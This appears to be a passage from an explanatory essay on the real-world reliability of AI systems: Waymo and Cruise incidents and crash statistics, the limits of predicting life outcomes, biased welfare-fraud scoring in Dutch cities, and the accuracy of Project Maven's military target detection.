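Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. According to Cruise, the law firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, officials a 45-second video showing the dragging, but had not mentioned the dragging themselves. The law firm said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead officials. GM shut down Cruise's robotaxi operations amid the investigations that followed. Officials often depend on the company for the recordings that show what its car did.

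### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly failed to do so in autumn 2025, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began an investigation in October.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes misjudged that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and moved the car past the bus. The rule against blocking priority vehicles had not caused this problem before the release. The new prediction method may have been an improvement elsewhere,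 and the fault appeared only when it was combined with that older rule.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to be taken to a garage. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported a total of 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In early December the school district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

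The January case had a different cause, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for the bus, and its software asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out.

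Five other vehicles also passed that bus. Human drivers do this so often that the Austin district had issued more than 7,000 violations. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident it did better than human drivers around school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Whether that is true depends on how often each group meets a stopped bus. Waymo's 24 violations are about 0.3% of 7,000, so it did better only if its cars made up more than about 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses in Austin. Waymo cited thousands of encounters a week nationwide but gave no figure for the city.

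The district's police also noted that about 98% of people who received a ticket did not get a second. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault can recur anywhere in the fleet until the company fixes it. But unlike a ticket, which changes one driver's behaviour, a successful fix improves every car.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays.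 The query is not a finding that the fix failed. The fix Waymo described did not address wrong answers from remote assistants.

### One power cut, many stopped cars

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, which can cut cars off from remote help.

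A power cut can overwhelm the remote assistants who help driverless cars, because many cars may need help at once. Suppose each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 has a 1% chance of needing help in a given minute. If the cars need help independently, requests average 10 per minute with a standard deviation of about 3, so 25 assistants would almost always be enough. If a power cut raises every car's chance to 30%, about 300 requests arrive in the same minute. Statisticians call such failures *correlated* because they share a cause.

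Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, and that a company that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing them. Crash rates don't include these blockages unless there is a collision, even if they delay an ambulance.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. This seems reasonable, since an earthquake could damage roads as well as knock out traffic signals and phone service.

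Waymo has dealt with another unusual hazard, flooding, by shrinking its operating domain. On 20 April 2026 one of its empty cars detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent remedy. The restriction made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater without improving their ability to judge it.

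### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares the crashes of its driverless cars with those of human drivers. The data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The middle column shows how many such crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

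| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo also had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. This comparison is less certain because the count is so small. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the same method gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. These intervals don't account for errors in the human benchmark.

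The benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo's researchers left out motorways and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They also raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. This adjustment is debatable because the rate may differ between cities. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

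### What independent analysts found

Waymo's staff did that analysis, although their methods have been peer-reviewed and the data are public. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The researchers read the description of each driverless crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This removed the scrapes that driverless-car companies must report but human drivers usually don't.

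On this measure, Waymo crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. Its cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. This difference probably explains why rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's figures. Teoh and colleagues also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. However, they used Waymo's mileage data, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

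Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that the study had far too few driverless crashes to compare with millions of human ones. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in the comparison, over about 50 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 203. The same method as before gives a reduction of between 60% and 76%. The huge number of human crashes helps, because it leaves little random error in the human rate. The objection is stronger for single cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported that its injury crash rate there was 84% below the human rate.

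A stronger criticism is that Waymo's lower rate of serious injuries may come partly from where it drives. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Severe crashes are less likely on slower streets.

Critics, including Streetsblog USA (2026), also think the human standard is too low. An average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that partly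 addresses the criticism. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features. The study did not isolate attentive drivers.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute also wants better federal data, because reading every crash report by hand will not be practical as fleets grow.

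### Tesla's missing mileage

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service and is trying to expand it. Like Waymo, it must report crashes to NHTSA, but no federal rule requires it to report how far its driverless cars travel. Waymo publishes that mileage voluntarily, while Tesla and Amazon's Zoox do not, according to Jalopnik. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate or tell whether ten crashes is a poor record over 1 million miles or a good one over 50 million.

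*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses crash reports alone to compare each reporting company's mix of crash types with that of human drivers. This could show that a company has an unusually large share of junction crashes, for example, but not whether it crashes more or less often than people do. The public data are not enough to determine whether Tesla's service is as safe as Waymo's or much worse.

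### How many miles would prove safety

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. Let $p$ be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. If miles are independent, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ clean miles, set this chance to 5%. Then $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

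$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. RAND, an American research organisation, published this calculation in 2016. Showing that the fleet's rate was at most half the human one would take twice as far. Serious injuries need much less driving. The human rate in Waymo's areas is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million clean miles would be enough.

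Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, 3.7 million short of 275 million. It had earlier reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed the mark in early July. But its record does not meet the condition of no deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* lists three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars, none of which investigators considered the cars' fault. In two, human drivers ran into a Waymo car from behind. The third appears to be a death in Dallas in August, when an SUV hit a man and he then struck the side of a Waymo car. Waymo said its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 miles per hour, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*.

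It is hard to decide whether to count these deaths. Counting every fatal crash that involved a Waymo car is somewhat harsh, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, so a death in a two-car crash counts once although two drivers were involved. But the national rate also includes deaths for which no driver was to blame, so it would be somewhat generous to count only the crashes that Waymo caused. Counting every fatal crash gives three deaths, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 7.75 and the distance needed to about 710 million miles. Waymo has not driven that far, and says it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result on deaths.

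Waymo's software also keeps changing, as the X-62A's did during its test flights. Combining miles from many releases is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect on safety but less so for judging the latest version. Suppose a release lasts eight weeks and covers 32 million miles without a death. On its own, that record gives an upper bound of 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. Earlier miles are still relevant if most of the software is the same, but nobody can say exactly how relevant. The school-bus fault came from a single change to a system that already had an excellent record. Waymo therefore bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and uses the crash record as a later check.

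Driverless cars face different roads, weather and driving habits in each new city. The results so far suggest that much of Waymo's performance carries over, since injury crashes were at least 65% below the human benchmark in all five areas. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, they were 87% below it. But Waymo notes that none of these areas has appreciable snowfall, so the 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. The company plans to open its service to the public in Denver before the end of 2026.

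## Predicting the course of people's lives

Social scientists have tried to predict what will happen to people over several years, and some governments use similar predictions to decide whom to investigate or detain. More data and better algorithms have improved these predictions surprisingly little.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test used a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents when the children were born and again when they were 1, 3, 5 and 9. They also visited homes, gave the children psychological tests, and questioned teachers and eventually the children. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, other researchers used this data to predict how the families would be doing when the children were 15.

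*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest and its results. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers withheld the other families' outcomes and used them to score the predictions. A total of 160 teams submitted valid entries.

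The score was $R^2$ on held-out data:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting $\bar{y}$ for every family scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for eviction, 0.05 for job training and 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.19 means that the squared errors were 19% smaller than those from predicting the average. Since $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$, the typical error was only 10% smaller.

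The organisers also built a simple benchmark with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best entries did only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many did worse. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports scores for the three yes-or-no outcomes. The best entry scored 0.044 on eviction, compared with 0.014 for the benchmark, and 0.028 on job loss, compared with 0.009. On job training it scored 0.050 and the benchmark scored 0.049, so thousands of extra variables added almost nothing there.

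The choice of method mattered little. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. The families that were hard to predict were mostly the same for every team.

A low $R^2$ doesn't always make a prediction useless, especially for rare events. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose that a tenth of families have a 30% risk of eviction and the rest have a risk of 3.3%, which gives the same 6% overall. A model that knew every family's exact risk would score

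$$R^2 = \frac{0.1(0.30-0.06)^2 + 0.9(0.033-0.06)^2}{0.06 \times 0.94} \approx 0.11$$

The model could not score higher, because nobody can tell which high-risk families will be evicted. But a charity that used it to help the riskiest tenth of families would reach half of the families who were going to be evicted.

### Which errors more data could remove

Researchers disagreed about why the scores were low. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data Challenge to Predict Fertility* (2024) lists three explanations: scientists' understanding of child development may be incomplete or wrong, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) instead emphasises noise in the outcomes and the long gap before them, during which unobserved shocks can occur.

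Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, offer a useful way to separate these explanations. Let $X$ be everything the data record about a child, $Y$ the child's outcome and $\hat{f}(X)$ the prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(Y\mid X)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{f}(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\right]$$

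The first part is *irreducible error*, the spread of outcomes among children who look identical in the data. The second is *learning error*, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for such children. Suppose two children have identical records, but one has a grade average of 2.0 and the other 4.0. A model predicts 2.8 for both. Its average squared error is 1.04, of which 1.00 comes from the difference between the children and 0.04 from predicting 2.8 instead of their average, 3.0. Data on more families could remove the 0.04 but not the 1.00.

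"Irreducible" here means irreducible with a given set of variables. Recording something new that distinguishes the two children would reduce the first part of the error. But it could increase the second, because a model with more variables has more relationships to estimate from the same number of families. Even 1,000 variables form 499,500 pairs, and the Challenge had only 2,121 families to train on.

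To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, with extra families whose children had done much better or worse in school than the best model predicted. They found three sources of irreducible error:

- **Events after the data were collected.** The model predicted a grade average of 3.06 for a girl the researchers call Bella, but her actual average was 1.50. Her father had died after the age-9 survey and her mother had become depressed.
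- **Missing variables.** Lola's average was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning during a difficult period, and no survey question covered that kind of help.
- **Measurement error.** Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available. In fact the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out. Her average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

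A better survey at age 9 could address all of these except the first. A later survey might have recorded the death of Bella's father, but it would have left less time to help her.

These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the fact. Other children lose a parent and keep their grades up, so knowing about the death might have improved the average prediction only a little. The interviews also can't show how much of the total error came from each source. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that seemed likely to improve the predictions much.

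### Hundreds of other outcomes

The Challenge's six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) checked this by using data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

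Some outcomes were much more predictable. The scores were 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But these outcomes tend to change slowly or predictably. A model with one variable also scored 0.53 on income. For height, a model given only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 matched the best of the thousands of models. Across all 484 outcomes, the median gain over a one-variable model was 0.01.

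The results also give some support to measurement error as an explanation. Outcomes that combined several survey questions had a median score of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others, perhaps because errors in individual answers partly cancel out. Even the higher score leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Cantrell and colleagues did not test some newer methods, including models pretrained on many data tables. Text may also contain information that surveys miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The result is promising, but an essay is a direct sample of verbal ability, so it should be a better guide to cognition and education than to a future eviction.

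### Six million Dutch residents

If too few cases were the main problem, national records should help a great deal. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, using a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One set of entrants trained on official register data for about 4 million people, and the other used a detailed survey with only 987 people whose outcomes were known.

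The contest used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity $s$ and positive predictive value, the same measures that researchers used for sepsis alerts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times s \times \text{PPV}}{s + \text{PPV}}$$

The best register model identified 64% of new parents, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child had one, for an F1 score of 0.59. The best survey model identified 66% of new parents, and 91% of its predicted parents had a child, for an F1 score of 0.76. These scores can't be compared with the much lower $R^2$ values from the American contest, because F1 and $R^2$ are different scales.

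Part of the survey's lead came from a higher share of new parents in its sample. When the researchers matched the shares, the survey scored 0.63, still no worse than the registers. Beyond about 100,000 people, extra register data barely improved the predictions. A fine-tuned language model and a network trained on people's life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below a more conventional model built from decision trees, though these entries date from 2024.

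The survey's great advantage was a question about whether people planned to have children. A model using only the answers to that question scored 0.64. Birth differs from most outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge, such as eviction, because many people decide to have a child.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated couples who all acted on their intentions, but whose month of conception, miscarriages and contraceptive failures were random. Even a model given all information except the outcomes of these random events would score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey sample. By these estimates, biological chance accounts for 25% to 58% of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. The simulation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as a break-up or a new job, so the highest achievable score is probably lower.

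### Welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch cities have used machine learning to decide whose welfare benefits to investigate. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam gave welfare recipients risk scores and investigated those with the highest scores, according to the web page *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the code, the training data and the model. They found that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

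van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, conclude that the system fell hardest on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have found the problem before using the model, by examining the categories built into it. They date the end of the system to 2023, after the Lighthouse investigation, instead of 2021.

By then, Dutch officials had other reasons to be careful. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had stopped SyRI, a government system for identifying welfare risks, because it violated the right to private and family life (OpenGlobalRights, *Hollow rights victories?*).

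Amsterdam tried to improve on Rotterdam's model with one called Smart Check. It screened new applications for benefits, while Rotterdam's scored people who already received them. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, Smart Check learned from past applications and used 15 pieces of information to label each new one as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the label.

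The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post, identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine. In its simplest form, such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{15} f_j(x_j)$$

Training determines the constant $\beta_0$ and the shape of each function $f_j$. Because the contributions are separate, staff can plot each one and see how much any fact about an applicant raised or lowered the score, which is an advantage over a neural network. But staff who understand exactly how the model reached a score may still be unable to tell whether the score is right.

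Tests before the launch showed bias, and the city revised the model. According to the blog, the city gave some past applications more weight in training. It then tried the model on live applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a summary, published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. MIT Technology Review (2025) reports that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

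According to the blog, the model was at first biased against migrants and men, and later against Dutch nationals and women. One possible reason is distribution shift, since a correction that balances errors on past applications may not balance them on new ones. Amsterdam deserves credit for finding this in a four-month pilot and stopping, whereas Rotterdam used its model for years. However, the pilot does not show that Amsterdam's caseworkers are fair without the model.

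### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that failures like these are to be expected. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They examine eight such systems, including COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and raise seven objections.

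| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student at high risk of dropping out may simply be moving to another city |
| The data may not record what matters | Courts care about crime, but their records show arrests |
| The training data may not match the place of use | Some areas using one bail tool had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data |
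| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, with 137 inputs, was about as accurate as a model with two |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | COMPAS had different false-alarm rates for different groups |
| Proper appeals are expensive | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have discouraged patients from protecting their kidneys |

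The fifth objection is partly mathematical. Suppose 20% of applications from group A contain serious errors, compared with 10% from group B. A model catches 60% of the faulty applications in each group, and half of its flags are correct in each group. Of 1,000 applications from group A, it correctly flags 120 and wrongly flags another 120 of the 800 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 15%. For group B, it wrongly flags 60 of 900, or 6.7%. A sound application from group A is therefore more than twice as likely to be investigated, even though the catch rate and the share of correct flags are the same for both groups. Unless the model is perfect, a city can equalise the false-alarm rates only by making one of those two measures unequal.

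Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how their systems avoid the seven problems. They accept that this matters less when the stakes are low, as with travel advertising. They suggest simple published rules as an alternative, or lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable when a government can detain people or cut off their income. The claim that all seven objections apply to every system is less well supported, because the paper has only partial or circumstantial evidence for each objection in the case of a life-insurance tool. Smart Check also fits the definition imperfectly, because it was used to assess whether an application needed investigation now, not to predict the applicant's future.

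### Whether a weak prediction can beat an official

The main reply is that officials have to make these decisions anyway, and their predictions may be worse. Irreducible error limits both a judge and a model if they have the same information. In the eviction example, the model with an $R^2$ of 0.11 would still be valuable if social workers choosing without it reached fewer than half of the families about to be evicted.

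The strongest evidence for this reply concerns bail. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could cut the number of people in pretrial detention by 40% and reduce racial disparities, without increasing crime. If the estimate is even roughly right, refusing to use the model would also do serious harm.

But this is an estimate, not an experimental result. The records can't show what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them, so researchers infer it from similar defendants who were released. The two groups may still differ in ways that judges noticed in court. In practice, a judge usually sees the score and can overrule it, so a court might not get the full benefit.

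However, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also point out that well-designed formulas simple enough to calculate by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. Officials might therefore get most of the benefit from a short formula that a defendant or applicant could check.

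Kleinberg and colleagues have also argued that some decisions need only a prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reply that few real decisions are like this, because the decision usually affects the outcome. A higher bail amount, for instance, can make reoffending more likely. Welfare screening is closer to the umbrella case, since investigating an application doesn't change whether it was accurate when the person submitted it. Amsterdam's task should therefore have been one of the easier ones, but its model still failed the pilot.

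A city could test the reply directly by assigning cases at random to officials working alone, officials with a simple formula, and officials with a machine-learning model. For welfare applications, results could arrive within months. For loans or child protection, it could take years to learn which group made better decisions.

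## Image recognition for military targeting

Armed forces use image recognition to find targets. Labelling a tank in a photograph is a narrower task than predicting the course of someone's life, but enemies hide and the surroundings differ from war to war. Outsiders also struggle to learn from mistakes, because militaries seldom disclose which strikes relied on AI.

The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Satellites make the problem worse. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a satellite company executive's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

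### From a detection to a strike

A detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Maven's training data included at least 4 million human-labelled images of military objects, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Users typically see only boxes that score above a threshold. As with sepsis alerts, lowering the threshold finds more real tanks but also produces more false alarms.

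The Maven Smart System is the larger product that displays these detections, and Palantir is its main software contractor. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The system can put drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. A yellow box marks a possible target, and a blue one marks friendly forces or a place on the no-strike list.

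People perform most of the steps after image recognition. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the software to highlight images for intelligence analysts to review. Soldiers then worked out which targets were lawful, ranked them and assigned them to firing units. The chain of command approved each strike, and analysts examined the damage afterwards. In a 2020 exercise, the software picked out a disused tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The system can also suggest which weapon to use, based on distance, fuel and time to strike.

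Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to accept or reject a target. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What the language models do

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Language models let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the models speed up decision-making but do not find targets in images.

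An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that American forces could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000 (Manson 2026, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book about Maven). These figures measure how many targets the forces can hit, not how many of those targets are correct.

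The language model and the detector can also change separately. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to move its classified work to other companies' models by October 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Changing the language model would not help a detector that cannot recognize tanks in snow, even if the new model were better.

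### How accurate the detectors have been

Most of the public accuracy figures come from officials' remarks or from Manson's reporting. Two reviews of Manson's book, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and *Point, click, destroy*, give some of its figures. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives others.

| Setting | Measure | Result | Who reported it |
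|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in 2017 | Accuracy, early and later | About 60%, then 80% | Pentagon officials |
| First models, in new terrain | Detection accuracy | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Manson, cited by Bot Mutiny |
| Early use in Somalia | Share of detections that were right | Below 50% | Manson, cited by Kraus |
| Afghanistan and the Philippines | Success rate | 70% and 30% | Manson, cited by *Point, click, destroy* |
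| 18th Airborne Corps, published in 2024 | Objects identified correctly | About 60% for the algorithm, 84% for soldiers | Bloomberg |

These figures do not form a trend, because they measure different things. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 tanks but also labels 90 lorries as tanks. In the terms used for sepsis alerts, its sensitivity is 60% and its positive predictive value is 40%. Sensitivity matters more to a unit that wants to find every tank, but a low positive predictive value puts lorry drivers at risk of being attacked by mistake.

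According to the figures, performance depended heavily on the scenery. In Afghanistan people walked across dusty yellow ground, while in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. This is covariate shift, as with the invented desert detector in the first section. Maven's models also made many errors on familiar footage. Developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, and more than half of the early detections there were still wrong.

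When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the detectors were not adapted to snow or tanks. They also struggled with tanks that had lost their turrets. The American team collected more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians locations to strike, and on its busiest day it sent 267. The team evidently fixed much of the problem once it had relevant images, though nobody has published the models' accuracy before and after retraining.

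Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, argued that using AI in war before it was reliable was the only way to improve it. The war in Ukraine is good evidence that use in war speeds up improvement. But early mistakes also harm bystanders near the target, and an army can learn a lot from exercises. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed during the system's development that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and who worked with its developers to improve it.

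There appears to be no newer public figure for Maven's accuracy. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (March 2026) still gave roughly 60%. Current detectors are probably better after years of extra data, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

### A program that was wrong and confident

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program started with images from one sensor, which viewed a lone surface-to-surface missile from a slant. It then had to use a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its accuracy at 90%.

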